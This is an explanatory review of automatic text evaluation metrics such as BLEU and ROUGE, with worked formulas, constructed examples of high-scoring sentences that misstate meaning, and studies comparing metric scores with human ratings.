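# How automatic text evaluation metrics rewarded form over meaning, from BLEU and ROUGE to language-model judges

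## How BLEU and ROUGE score a text

An automatic evaluation metric is a program that scores the quality of machine-written text. Researchers use these scores to compare systems that translate, summarise or answer questions, to decide whether a change to a system helped, and sometimes to train the system. Two metrics shaped the field. A team at IBM introduced BLEU for machine translation in 2001, and Chin-Yew Lin and his colleagues at the University of Southern California developed ROUGE for summaries over the next few years.

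BLEU and ROUGE count the words and short phrases that the text being tested, called the candidate, shares with a reference, a text that a person wrote for the same purpose, such as a professional translation of the same article. The calculation doesn't represent what the words mean, so a candidate can share most of its wording with a good text and still get a fact wrong, or get every fact right in different words and score badly. Researchers have documented this problem for two decades, first in word-counting metrics and later in the neural networks and language models that replaced them.

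### The cost of human ratings

Before BLEU, finding out whether a translation system had improved meant paying people to read its output. The US defence research agency ARPA (today DARPA) sponsored some of the largest of these evaluations, and *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* (White, O'Connell and O'Mara, 1994) describes how the method changed. In 1992, panels of professional translators graded the machine output much as they would have graded a human translator's work. The organisers dropped the panels because few specialists could commit a week or more and those who came struggled to agree. Later rounds used ordinary readers who knew only English and gave two separate ratings.

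Adequacy is how much of the source's meaning a translation preserves. The raters could not read the source, so they took fragments of a professional translation, most of them shorter than a sentence, and judged how much of the information in each appeared in the machine's version. Fluency is how grammatical and natural a text is, regardless of its content. Raters judged it sentence by sentence without consulting the professional translation, so they did not know whether the content was accurate. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) reproduced the five-point scales in use by 2005. Adequacy ran from none of the professional translation's meaning to all of it, and fluency from incomprehensible to flawless English. A smooth sentence that reversed the facts could earn a 5 for fluency and a 1 or 2 for adequacy.

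Human evaluation took a lot of work. In January 1994, thirty evaluators made an average of 769 judgments each in a single day. The results were also hard to compare with those of other evaluations. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues complained in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation* (2002) that rating committees changed from one exercise to the next, and that it was unclear whether a 4 on a five-point scale meant the same as a 6 on a seven-point one.

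Human judgments of summaries were also inconsistent. In *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Summaries* (2002), Lin and Hovy examined 5,921 human judgments of single-document summaries. Many systems had copied the same sentences from the same articles, so Lin and Hovy could check whether each assessor scored them consistently. In 18% of the judgments, the assessor had given the same sentence different scores against the same passage of the reference.

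IBM presented its alternative in July 2001, at a meeting of a DARPA language-technology programme. DARPA responded by commissioning NIST, the US standards institute, to build a scoring tool based on the IBM method, according to *Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality Using N-gram Co-Occurrence Statistics* (Doddington, 2002). In its plan for the following year's translation evaluation, NIST (2002) told participants to expect automatic results within minutes of submission. Human raters would still score the same output, but according to a footnote, later evaluations might not use them if automatic scoring proved adequate.

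### BLEU step by step

BLEU is short for "bilingual evaluation understudy", where "understudy" means a stand-in for the human judge. It compares texts by their n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For example, "American plane" is a 2-gram, or bigram, and "to the American plane" is a 4-gram. The score starts from precision, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in a reference.

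Plain precision is easy to exploit. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2001), in *Bleu*, gave the example of a candidate that consists of the word "the" seven times over, with "The cat is on the mat" as one reference and "There is a cat on the mat" as another. Every word of the candidate occurs in a reference, so its precision is 7/7. The remedy is clipping. For each word, the program finds the largest number of times that the word occurs in any single reference, and gives credit for no more than that number. "The" occurs twice in the first of these references and once in the other, so the candidate gets credit for two words out of seven. The same rule applies to longer n-grams, and gives one precision for each length n:

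pₙ = (clipped n-gram matches in all candidate sentences) ÷ (n-grams in all candidate sentences)

BLEU takes both sums over the whole test set. It is intended to score a body of translations and works poorly on single sentences. Lin and Och pointed out in *Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality Using Longest Common Subsequence* (2004) that a sentence with no matching 4-gram scores zero, no matter how good its shorter matches are.

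BLEU then combines the precisions for n = 1 to 4 with a geometric mean, multiplying the four numbers and taking the fourth root. Precision drops quickly as n grows because long runs of words seldom match exactly, so single words would make up most of an ordinary average. The geometric mean responds to proportional change, so halving any one of the four precisions lowers the score by the same 16%.

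A very short candidate could still do well, because precision takes no account of what the candidate leaves out. The usual cure is to measure recall too, the share of the reference that the candidate reproduces. With several references that becomes awkward. Each translator may have chosen a different word for the same thing, and a good candidate should use one of those words, not all of them. IBM's substitute was a brevity penalty, BP, which depends only on length. Let c be the total length of the candidates and r the total length of the references, taking for each sentence the reference closest in length to the candidate:

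BP = 1 if c > r

BP = e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

Long candidates need no penalty of their own, since surplus words that match nothing already lower the precision. The complete formula, with equal weights, is:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The result lies between 0 and 1, and many papers multiply it by 100.

BLEU's inventors expected people to try to game it. In *Machine Translation Evaluation* (2002), Papineni wrote that the brevity penalty "acts like a cheating detector", and Papineni's paper with Roukos presented clipping as a counter to cheating by repetition. Doddington also saw the penalty as a way to "help prevent gaming", and proposed a variant that gave common n-grams less weight than rare ones, partly because they are the easiest to collect. These safeguards work only on length, repetition or word frequency, so they penalize a candidate that is too short or that repeats "the"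 seven times, but not one of normal length and vocabulary that misreports the source.

Callison-Burch and colleagues used a real machine translation from NIST's 2005 evaluation to explain how BLEU is calculated. The source sentence is about a man named Orejuela, whom guards are taking to a plane. The machine translation, called the candidate, reads "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane ..." It has 18 tokens, counting each punctuation mark as one. It is compared with four human translations, called references, one of which reads "Orejuela appeared calm as he was led to the American plane which will take ..."

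| n | N-grams in the candidate | Matches after clipping | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 15 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 17 | 10 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 16 | 5 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 15 | 3 | 0.20 |

Three single tokens earn nothing: "when", "taken" and the second comma, which clipping removes because no reference has more than one. The three matching 4-grams are "to the American plane", "to Miami, Florida" and "Miami, Florida" with its full stop. The reference closest in length also has 18 tokens, so r/c is 1 and the brevity penalty is e⁰, which is 1. That leaves:

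BLEU = 1 × (15/18 × 10/17 × 5/16 × 3/15)^(1/4) ≈ 0.42

The candidate is missing its subject and the verb that should follow "will", so a reader cannot tell who went to Miami. The program does not penalize either omission directly. Orejuela's name is in all four references, but the program checks only the words that the candidate contains. "Taken" is a good substitute for "led", but it scores no better than a random word would. The formula also does not fix the order of the matching fragments, so someone could shuffle them into nonsense without lowering the score.

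If the candidate is cut to its last five tokens, "to Miami, Florida." (counting punctuation), every n-gram in it occurs in a reference, so all four precisions are 1. The brevity penalty is e^(1 − 18/5), or about 0.07, which lowers the score from 1 to about 0.07.

### ROUGE and the turn to recall

Researchers in summarisation took up the idea within a year. They commonly tested their systems at the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), an annual exercise in which NIST gave participants news articles to summarise and had assessors judge the results. Summaries of single articles were limited to 100 words. In *Automatic Evaluation of Summaries Using N-gram Co-Occurrence Statistics* (2003), Lin and Hovy ran IBM's BLEU script unchanged on the 2001 summaries. The results were promising, but BLEU measures precision, and the human ratings it was supposed to predict measured something closer to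 recall.

A DUC assessor went through the reference summary in units of about a sentence. For each unit, the assessor marked every passage of the system's summary that shared content with it and recorded whether those passages expressed all, most, some or hardly any of the unit's content. These answers counted as 1, 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The coverage score was their sum divided by the number of units in the reference. It measured how much of the important content survived, which matters most to someone who will read the summary in place of the article. The word limit kept a system from raising its coverage by writing more. Each comparison used a single reference, which avoided the difficulty that had kept recall out of BLEU.

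Lin and Hovy therefore kept the n-gram matching and changed the denominator. Lin later named the resulting family of measures ROUGE, for "Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation". For n-grams of length n:

ROUGE-N = (n-grams of the reference that also occur in the candidate) ÷ (n-grams in the reference)

If there are several references, the sums run over all of them. As in BLEU, a repeated n-gram counts only as many times as it appears in both the candidate and the reference. The reference that ends "which will take him to Miami, Florida" has 20 tokens and 19 bigrams. The Orejuela candidate matches 15 of the tokens and 10 of the bigrams, so its ROUGE-1 is 0.75 and its ROUGE-2 is 0.53. The missing name does lower ROUGE-1 here, but only by 0.05, the same amount as the missing word "as".

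ROUGE-L drops the fixed phrase length. It uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a reference X of m words and a candidate Y of n words, Lin and Och defined:

R = LCS(X, Y) ÷ m

P = LCS(X, Y) ÷ n

ROUGE-L = (1 + β²) × R × P ÷ (R + β² × P)

R is recall, P is precision, and the constant β sets their relative weight. They count equally at β = 1, and the result approaches recall alone as β grows. The 18-token Orejuela candidate shares 15 tokens with the 20-token reference, all in the same order, so R is 15/20, P is 15/18, and ROUGE-L at β = 1 is 0.79.

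Lin and Och were concerned that BLEU can give the same score to a sentence that keeps the reference's meaning and one that reverses it. Suppose the reference is "police killed the gunman" and the candidates are "police kill the gunman", which a real system had produced, and "the gunman kill police". Each candidate shares three single words and one bigram with the reference, so if BLEU uses only single words and bigrams, both score the square root of 3/4 × 1/3, which is 0.5. ROUGE-L gives them 0.75 and 0.5, because only the first candidate keeps "police", "the" and "gunman" in the reference's order. This is an improvement, but it comes from word order alone. ROUGE-L also gives 0.5 to "the gunman police killed", which is clumsy but can still be understood correctly, so it scores the same as the sentence that reverses the event.

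### Closeness as a sign of quality

BLEU assumes that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional one, which Papineni called the metric's central thesis. ROUGE shares this assumption, which Lin and Hovy adopted for summaries almost word for word.

There was reason to doubt this, because the same researchers had collected evidence of how much good texts differ from one another. In the 2001 DUC data, assessors judged that a second person's summary of an article covered only about 40% of the reference's content, and about 29% for sets of several articles. Even names varied. In their paper on Arabic, Chinese, French and Spanish, Papineni and colleagues reported that human translators agreed on names about 80% of the time when working from French or Spanish, and about 60% when working from Arabic or Chinese. Lin and Hovy concluded in 2002 that no n-gram method could handle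 synonyms and paraphrase without many reference summaries, and could not say how many would be enough.

The case for the assumption was therefore empirical. If a metric's scores rose and fell with human ratings, it was useful whatever it left out. For BLEU, the agreement looked very close. Papineni reported correlations of 0.99 for translations from Chinese and 0.98 for translations from Arabic, where 1 is perfect. For French, the correlation was 0.94 with adequacy and 0.99 with fluency, and for Spanish it was 0.98 and 0.96.

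Those numbers come from few data points. In the Chinese test, 20 people rated three machine systems and two human translators on 50 sentences. The Arabic test also had five entries, two of them human. The French test had six entries and the Spanish test five, with one professional translator in each. Papineni deliberately mixed people and machines to test the metric across the whole range of quality. The mixture also makes a high correlation easier to reach, because any metric that scores professionals well above the machines of 2001 already gets most of the ranking right.

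Doddington checked the two groups separately. BLEU scores correlated closely with human ratings among commercial systems translating from Chinese, but much less among professional translators, even though the raters had found a comparable spread of quality in both groups. Doddington attributed this to subtler differences between professionals, which n-gram counts do not capture well. If so, BLEU was most reliable when translations were bad and could be expected to become less useful as they improved.

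These are also system-level results. The researchers averaged each system's scores over the test set and checked whether the averages put the systems in the right order. None of these figures measures segment-level agreement, a harder test of whether a metric correctly ranks individual outputs for the same input.

Papineni and colleagues held that BLEU's single-word matches account for adequacy and its longer matches for fluency. The French and Spanish data fitted this, as single words predicted adequacy best and longer phrases predicted fluency better. They found this natural, since adequacy is "more about getting the words right". That was a fair approximation for the systems of the time, because a translation that had most of the right words usually had most of the right meaning. But raters had scored adequacy by the information that came through, and a translation can get that wrong with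 nearly all the right words. "The gunman kill police" shares most of its words with "police killed the gunman" but reverses who killed whom.

For summaries of single articles, unmodified BLEU had a rank correlation with human coverage scores of 0.66 with one reference and 0.82 with three. Lin and Hovy got better results with single-word recall, a simpler measure. After they removed common function words such as "the", its correlation was between 0.88 and 0.99, depending on the task and the length of the summary. Matching longer phrases lowered the correlation. One reason they gave was that a summary with "United States of America" scores higher on long matches than one with "United States", even though a summariser should prefer the shorter name.

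One system in Lin and Hovy's earlier study showed that counting matching words can underrate a summary's content. Its summaries consisted mainly of headlines, and assessors ranked it fifth of sixteen for content, but the n-gram scores ranked it between sixth and eighth. Lin and Hovy thought this was probably because clipped headline style does not match the wording of ordinary news prose.

The DUC ratings did not penalize false statements. Coverage recorded which parts of the reference a summary contained, and the separate quality ratings dealt with grammar, cohesion and coherence, so an invented sentence hurt a summary only by taking up space. This hardly mattered in 2001, because most systems built their summaries by copying whole sentences from the article, and a copied sentence is seldom false. ROUGE therefore gained its reputation as a measure of content on systems that had little scope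 to produce false statements, and the correlations do not show how it would behave on systems that write their own sentences.

Since then there have been three generations of scorers, and the older ones remain in use. String metrics, such as BLEU, ROUGE and the character-based chrF, count the words or characters that a candidate shares with a reference. Learned metrics, such as BERTScore, BLEURT and COMET, use a neural network's numerical representations of the texts, and many are trained on human ratings. Language-model judges are general-purpose language models prompted to score a text or choose the better of two.

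## Constructed sentences that score well and mean the wrong thing

The formulas for BLEU and ROUGE are public, so a researcher can work out which changes to a text don't affect its score, and then write a bad text that scores well. This exposes the problem without a panel of raters, because anyone can see that a scrambled sentence is worse than an intact one.

### Rearranging a translation without lowering its score

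Callison-Burch and colleagues constructed such sentences from the machine translation about Orejuela, which has a BLEU score of 0.42. The score depends on the number of matching n-grams and on length, so any rearrangement that preserves both also preserves the score. Splitting the translation wherever two neighbouring words form a bigram that no reference contains gives pieces that can be reordered without breaking a match. No matching 3-gram or 4-gram can cross a split, because it consists entirely of matching bigrams.

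A candidate of k tokens has k − 1 bigrams. If b of them match, there are k − 1 − b marks, which divide the candidate into k − b pieces. The number of possible orders is:

(k − b)! = (18 − 10)! = 8! = 40,320

The eight pieces are "appeared calm", "when", "he was", "taken", "to the American plane", a comma, "which will", and "to Miami, Florida" with its full stop. One of the 40,320 orders reads "which will taken he was, to Miami, Florida. when appeared calm to the American plane", and it also scores 0.42. A few orders happen to score higher than the original. For example, putting "he was" directly before "to Miami" creates the bigram "was to", which one of the references contains.

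As translations improve, there are fewer ways to rearrange them. A candidate identical to a reference has k − 1 matching bigrams, so it forms a single piece with only one possible order. Translations in 2005 were far from identical to their references. Callison-Burch and colleagues counted the possible orders for every sentence from the system with the second-highest BLEU score in that year's NIST evaluation, and some sentences had more than 10⁷³.

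BLEU also allows a candidate to combine matches from different references. Callison-Burch and colleagues joined "was being led to the", "calm as he was", "would take", "carry him" and "seemed quite", all of which occur somewhere in the four references, and added the unmatched words "when" and "taken". The result has the same 15, 10, 5 and 3 matches as the real translation and the same score of 0.42. It contains both "take" and "carry", which different translators chose for the same source word, and each added reference increases the risk of such doubling.

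Words that match nothing are freer still. Callison-Burch and colleagues pointed out that "black" and "helicopters" could replace "when" and "taken" at no cost.

### A false report that outscores a true one

These strings are obviously bad translations, but an unmatched word can do more harm in a fluent sentence, where a reader has no warning of the error. Suppose the reference is a line from a medical report, "the scan shows no fracture in the left wrist". The table gives the matches for four candidates. Each has nine words, like the reference, so the brevity penalty is 1 for all four.

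| Candidate | 1-grams | 2-grams | 3-grams | 4-grams | ROUGE-1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the scan shows a fracture in the left wrist | 8/9 | 6/8 | 4/7 | 2/6 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| B: imaging found that the left wrist is not broken | 3/9 | 2/8 | 1/7 | 0/6 | 0.33 | 0 |
| C: the scan shows no break in the left wrist | 8/9 | 6/8 | 4/7 | 2/6 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| D: the scan shows no fracture in the right wrist | 8/9 | 6/8 | 5/7 | 4/6 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

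Candidate A reports a fracture that the patient does not have. It differs from the reference by one word, so its ROUGE-1 is 8/9, and its BLEU score is:

(8/9 × 6/8 × 4/7 × 2/6)^(1/4) ≈ 0.60

Candidate B is correct, but it shares only the words "the left wrist" with the reference. It has no matching 4-gram, so its BLEU score is zero. Researchers often avoid such zeros by smoothing. The method Lin and Och introduced in 2004 adds 1 to both the number of matching n-grams and the total number for each n-gram length above one. This raises B to 0.25 and A to 0.66, so the false report still scores much higher.

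The other two candidates show how little the scores depend on the seriousness of an error. "No break" is a harmless rewording and "a fracture" reverses the finding, but they get identical scores because each puts one unmatched word near the middle of the sentence. Naming the wrong wrist scores higher than either. "Right" is the second-to-last word, so it keeps only two of the six 4-grams from matching, while an unmatched word in the middle affects four.

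More references would only partly help. If one of them were "the left wrist is not broken", B's score would rise sharply, but A's would not fall, because in BLEU an added reference never cancels a match with another.

Ordinary sentences show the same pattern. *SPICE* (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) compares captions from MS COCO, a collection of photographs with human-written descriptions. "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" and "A giraffe standing on top of a green field" share five consecutive words, and BLEU is about 0.4 when one is the reference for the other. Two captions of the same photograph, one about a metal pot of "diced veggies" and the other about a pan of "chopped vegetables", have no words in common. The paper concludes that shared n-grams are neither necessary nor sufficient for two sentences to mean the same thing.

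### Whole texts that outscore better ones

In *The Limits of N-Gram Translation Evaluation Metrics*, Culy and Riehemann (2003) tested BLEU's assumption that good translations resemble one another. They scored published German translations of the Gospel of Luke and *Tom Sawyer* against other published translations of the same book, and included the output of two commercial translation programs in the comparison.

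With four references, the lowest-scoring human version of Luke got 0.18 and one of the programs got 0.20. For *Tom Sawyer* the scores were 0.19 and 0.22, even though the program's German was often incomprehensible. It translated "your saying so don't make it so" as something like "your proverb makes it therefore not with it". The human version of Luke scored lower because it was a free translation and most of the references were strict ones.

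Some of the human translations may deserve their low scores because they depart from the original. Culy and Riehemann found that translators of *Tom Sawyer* changed items in the list of treasures that Tom collects from his friends. One translator turned the one-eyed kitten into a rabbit, and another turned the tadpoles into a piece of string.

Another of Culy and Riehemann's tests avoids this difficulty. They scored one German Bible's versions of Matthew, Mark and John as though they were translations of Luke. Matthew, and especially Mark, scored about as well as the machine translations of Luke, even though they are fluent translations of different books on the same subject. All the scores were low, however, and they still thought that a high score probably indicated a good translation.

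When Lin (2004) introduced ROUGE, he used the sentences about the police and the gunman to show that ROUGE-N, like BLEU, can miss a reversed meaning. In 2007, Jonas Sjöbergh built whole summaries to exploit the metric. His program used a Markov model of the source text, a record of which words follow which, and at each step chose a word likely to raise the ROUGE score. The summaries scored well, but a human reader would not have called them good.

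Schluter (2017), in *The limits of automatic summarisation according to ROUGE*, asked how high a ROUGE score could go. She used 30 sets of news articles from the 2004 DUC exercise, each with four human summaries. A program that could see those summaries built an extract by repeatedly adding the sentence that scored best for its length. Its extracts averaged 50.5 out of 100 on ROUGE-1, while human summaries scored 39.92 when Schluter compared each one with the other three. On ROUGE-2, extracts chosen for that measure scored 19.61 and the human summaries 9.39.

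The extracts consist of real sentences from the articles, so they are not nonsense. The program also had an advantage over the human writers because it had access to the references. Still, the comparison shows that skilled summarisers fall far short of the best available score. No summary can reach 100, because the score is an average over references that use different words. Schluter also proved that finding the highest-scoring extract is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. In practice, her simple step-by-step program did about as well as an exact search.

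A program can also score well on ROUGE without seeing the references. Mu and Lim (2022), in *Universal Evasion Attacks on Summarization Scoring*, trained a neural network to predict which words of an article would appear in its reference summary. They then strung those words together in the order of the article, keeping runs of three words or more where they could. For one cricket story, the output began with a proper sentence and ended "three in the. the Ashes and he s." It scored 56.84 on ROUGE-1, while a leading summariser's readable version scored 55.45. Over the whole test set, the broken texts scored higher than the best summarisers' output on both ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L.

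In *Climbing Mount BLEU*, Smith, Hardmeier and Tiedemann (2016) similarly constructed high-scoring English translations of 3,052 German sentences from 52 documents. They started with the English output of Moses, a widely used system that builds sentences from a table of translated phrases. A second program made random changes, such as swapping two phrases or choosing another translation for one, and kept a change only if it raised the document's BLEU score. After about 33 million attempted changes, the average score had risen from 19.3 to 50.4 out of 100.

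Smith and colleagues then compared the original and high-BLEU versions of the first 100 sentences without knowing which was which. They preferred the original for 59 sentences and the high-BLEU version for 23, and called 18 a tie. One German sentence says that certain measures partly undermine the democratic system of the United States. The high-BLEU version reads "the democratic system in this sense, the measures partially undermine the american." The test was small and the researchers did the judging themselves, but a gain of 31 BLEU points should have been obvious even in a small sample.

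### Whether real systems write such text

A single constructed sentence that is false but scores well proves that a high score does not guarantee the right meaning. It cannot show how often this happens, because its author chose it for its fault. A metric could fail on every constructed sentence and still rank real systems correctly, if those systems never produced anything similar. Callison-Burch and colleagues accepted this limit, calling their argument theoretical and their variants artificial. They then turned to real rankings, including one from 2005 in which the entry that human raters ranked first came sixth by BLEU score.

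One reasonable defence of BLEU is that its inventors designed it for whole test sets, where an undeserved score on one sentence should matter little. Coughlin (2003) compared BLEU with 124 human evaluations at Microsoft and found that the two agreed closely when the test data stayed the same or the test file was large enough. Even Callison-Burch and colleagues recommended BLEU for tracking changes to a single system and for comparing systems of similar design.

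A large test set does not prevent the problem, because someone could scramble every sentence at its unmatched bigrams without changing the total number of matches. The defence therefore depends on how real systems behave, and the experiment by Smith and colleagues offers it some support. Moses has an internal score for candidate translations, which takes into account how natural the English is. That score fell as BLEU rose, so a normal system would have rejected most of these scrambled sentences.

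Systems can also leave out content without scrambling the rest. In 2008, Chiang, DeNeefe and colleagues, in *Decomposability of Translation Metrics for Improved Evaluation and Efficient Algorithms*, agreed that BLEU was made for comparing versions of one system, but showed that it could fail even at that. They allowed a Chinese–English system to skip words of its input, and its BLEU score rose significantly. In one reference translation, urban construction had become a new hotspot for foreign investment in Qinghai, a Chinese province. The system's output, "become new foreign investment hotspot", omitted both the subject and the place.

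Dropping a word sometimes improves a translation, since some Chinese particles have no English counterpart. Chiang and colleagues therefore tested a version of the translation system that could skip only entire sentences. It left 8–10% of the input untranslated, yet its BLEU score was not significantly lower than the normal system's. BLEU's brevity penalty compares total lengths, so extra words in one sentence make up for missing words in another. When the researchers changed the penalty so that no sentence could earn credit for more words than its reference had, the sentence-skipping system's score dropped severely.

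Real systems also produced fluent sentences with the meaning reversed. Isozaki, Hirao and colleagues (2010), in *Automatic Evaluation of Translation Quality for Distant Language Pairs*, studied translation from Japanese, whose word order differs so much from English that the statistical systems of the time often put whole clauses in the wrong place. Their main example is a sentence that means "he was interested in world history because he read the book". Most of these systems translated it as "he read the book because he was interested in world history", which swaps cause and effect. All 11 words match, as do 9 of 10 bigrams, 6 of 9 3-grams and 4 of 8 4-grams:

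BLEU = (11/11 × 9/10 × 6/9 × 4/8)^(1/4) ≈ 0.74

Only one bigram fails to match, so the formula of Callison-Burch and colleagues gives this sentence just two possible orders. A simple reordering is enough to produce the false meaning, and an internal check for natural English would not catch it. The best-known online statistical translator of the time also turned the Japanese for "Mary killed John" into "John killed Mary", which scores a perfect 1 on ROUGE-1.

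Isozaki and colleagues proposed measuring word order across the whole sentence. They numbered the words by their position in the reference and used Kendall's τ to measure how many pairs appeared in the same order in the candidate. The statistic runs from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for identical order. The sentence about the book scores −0.24, so the measure penalizes the swapped clauses. But "the scan shows a fracture in the left wrist" would still score 1, because the words it shares with the correct report are all in the same order.

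## Comparisons of metric scores with human ratings

To find out how often a metric misjudges the output of real systems, researchers collect human ratings of many outputs and check how closely the metric's scores follow them. They call this meta-evaluation. Most of the evidence comes from translation, where the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) collects new ratings each year and invites research groups to submit metrics.

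### Measures of agreement

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, list several ways to compare systems' average human scores with their average metric scores. The traditional one is Pearson's correlation. If system k has an average human score hₖ and an average metric score mₖ, and h̄ and m̄ are the means over all systems, then:

r = Σ(hₖ − h̄)(mₖ − m̄) ÷ √(Σ(hₖ − h̄)² × Σ(mₖ − m̄)²)

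The Pearson correlation between metric scores and human scores is 1 if the systems lie on a rising straight line when plotted, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and 0 if there is no linear relationship. Its square, R², is the share of the variation in human scores that a straight-line fit to the metric scores accounts for.

A single unusual system can change r a great deal. Suppose raters give four systems 70, 71, 72 and 73 points, and a metric gives them 31, 27, 33 and 29. The correlation is 0. Now add a fifth, very bad system, with 40 points from the raters and 10 from the metric. The correlation rises to 0.97, although the metric is no better at telling the four good systems apart. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, showed that outliers of this kind had affected the correlations reported at WMT, and had often made researchers too confident in a metric.

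Pairwise accuracy, the share of all pairs of systems that the metric puts in the same order as the raters, is less sensitive to outliers. In the example it is 3 out of 6 for the four good systems and 7 out of 10 when the bad one is included, so the outlier still raises the score, but much less.

Pairwise accuracy counts a reversed order as a full error even if the raters could hardly separate the two systems. Since 2024, WMT has therefore used soft pairwise accuracy (SPA). For each pair, a statistical test gives a p-value between 0 and 1 that expresses how confidently one system outranks the other. The calculation does this once with the human scores and once with the metric's, and averages the gap over all pairs:

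SPA = 1 − average of |p(human) − p(metric)|

An uninformative metric that gave every pair a p-value of 0.5 would still have an SPA of at least 0.5, so an SPA near 0.5 is very poor.

At the segment level, WMT compares only translations of the same source passage, and counts how often the metric agrees with the raters about which one is better or whether they are tied. Metrics rarely give two translations exactly the same score, so the calculation treats differences below a threshold as ties. Each pair has three possible answers, so segment scores are usually lower than system scores. The two scores measure different things, so a metric's 0.85 for systems and its 0.50 for segments should each be compared only with other metrics' scores on the same measure.

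### The 2005 NIST evaluation and the Systran test

An outlier can also lower a correlation, as it did in NIST's Arabic–English evaluation of 2005. Seven entries had both BLEU scores and human ratings, and the entry that raters ranked first came sixth by BLEU. Callison-Burch and colleagues calculated R² with and without it:

| Human rating | All seven entries | Without the outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | 0.14 | 0.87 |
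| Fluency | 0.002 | 0.742 |

English speakers who knew no Arabic produced the outlier by choosing among machine translations of each phrase and then editing the result. The other six entries came from fully automatic statistical systems of the same type, trained on the same texts, and most of their developers had tuned them to raise BLEU.

In the reference translation of one sentence, Iran had announced that its foreign minister, Kharazi, would boycott a conference after the king of Jordan accused Iran of meddling in Iraq. The system that BLEU ranked second left out that Kharazi would stay away, and its two raters gave it 3 and 2 out of 5 for adequacy. The edited entry conveyed everything and got 5 and 4. Yet the two had similar numbers of n-grams that matched the reference. For sequences of one to four words, the counts were 27, 20, 15 and 10 for the first and 24, 19, 15 and 12 for the second.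 The counts were close partly because the edited version used "will not attend" for "would boycott" and "interfering" for "meddling".

Because BLEU was arguably never meant for text that people had edited, Callison-Burch and colleagues also tested whether it underrates Systran, a commercial program that translated automatically using hand-written rules. They compared Systran on French–English text with two statistical systems, one trained on 14–15 million words per language and the other on a sixty-fourth of that. They chose the smaller system because its BLEU score was close to Systran's but still higher. Three judges rated 300 sentences from each system for adequacy and fluency, and their ratings showed that BLEU had vastly underestimated Systran.

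In both cases BLEU underrated good translations rather than overrating bad ones. But underrating one system moves others up the ranking, and in 2005 those included a system that had dropped the main point of a sentence. The tests also help explain why BLEU had looked so reliable. Statistical systems of one type tend to make similar mistakes, and among them a translation with more matching n-grams was usually better.

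Some groups had tried to improve translation by working out which sense of an ambiguous word was intended, but had detected no improvement. Callison-Burch and colleagues suggested that this work might be worth re-evaluating with human raters, since BLEU scores may not have reflected the benefit.

### Larger collections of comparisons

In *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, Reiter (2018) gathered 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations from 34 papers. He concluded that the evidence supported BLEU for diagnostic use in machine translation, which its inventors had proposed, but not for evaluating other kinds of text, judging individual texts, or testing scientific hypotheses.

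The restriction to translation matters because other fields had borrowed the metric. In *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG*, Novikova, Dušek and colleagues (2017) studied programs that turn structured data, such as a restaurant's name, price range and location, into sentences. They had people rate the output of three systems on three datasets, with separate ratings for how informative, how natural and how good overall each sentence was. They compared these ratings with a wide range of metrics, including BLEU and ROUGE. The metrics agreed at best weakly with the ratings of individual sentences. The averages for whole systems were more reliable, and the researchers thought that metrics could still help developers find cases where a system performs badly.

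The largest comparison for translation came from Microsoft. In *To Ship or Not to Ship*, Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021) used 2.3 million human judgments of sentences from 4,380 systems to test how often metrics picked the better of two systems when scores were averaged over a whole test set. BLEU agreed with the human raters on about 75% of the pairs, and the learned metric COMET on about 83%. They concluded that relying on BLEU alone had held back the development of better systems.

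### How human ratings changed

All these studies treat the human ratings as correct. For years WMT relied largely on direct assessment, in which a rater reads a translation and gives it a single number. That number mixes adequacy with fluency and doesn't show what the rater disliked.

In two newer methods, raters mark the errors in a translation. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), experts mark each faulty passage and record the error's severity and type. The experts do not give an overall score; a formula calculates it from their marks. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual formula, which takes off 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one. Error Span Annotation (ESA) is cheaper. Raters mark minor and major errors without naming the type, then score the whole translation from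 0 to 100, where 0 is labelled "broken", 33 "flawed", 66 "good" and 100 "perfect".

WMT (2026) defines a minor error as an imperfection that leaves the core message intact, such as awkward phrasing, and a major error as one that confuses the meaning or misrepresents the source. Under MQM, a translation that turned "no fracture" into "a fracture" would therefore lose 5 points, the same as a correct translation with five awkward phrases. The method makes raters look for errors of meaning, but the total score can still fail to distinguish them from problems of style.

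In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators, who could see the whole document, use MQM to re-rate the best WMT 2020 systems for English–German and Chinese–English. Their ranking differed substantially from the crowd workers' ranking from WMT. The professionals clearly preferred human translations to machine ones, a preference that was much less evident in the crowd workers' ratings. Some neural metrics agreed with the professionals better than the crowd workers did.

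Crowd workers may have disagreed with professionals because they rewarded form. It is easy to see whether a sentence reads well, but finding a mistranslation requires comparing the sentence carefully with the source or a reference. A rater who works fast and gives one number has little reason to make that comparison. By 2020 the best systems produced fluent translations, so many of their remaining errors would have been easy to miss. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, also cite earlier evidence that fluency affects how much users trust a translation, whether or not it is accurate. The disagreement doesn't prove that crowd workers rewarded form, though, because they might also have been careless in ways unrelated to fluency, and the professionals had a different task as well as more skill.

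Even professional annotators miss many errors. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared WMT's ESA marks with those of highly skilled translators who followed a more thorough procedure. The translators caught 90% of the errors that WMT's annotators had marked, but these made up only 21% of all the errors the translators found. A metric that correctly penalized the errors WMT's annotators missed would agree less with WMT's ratings.

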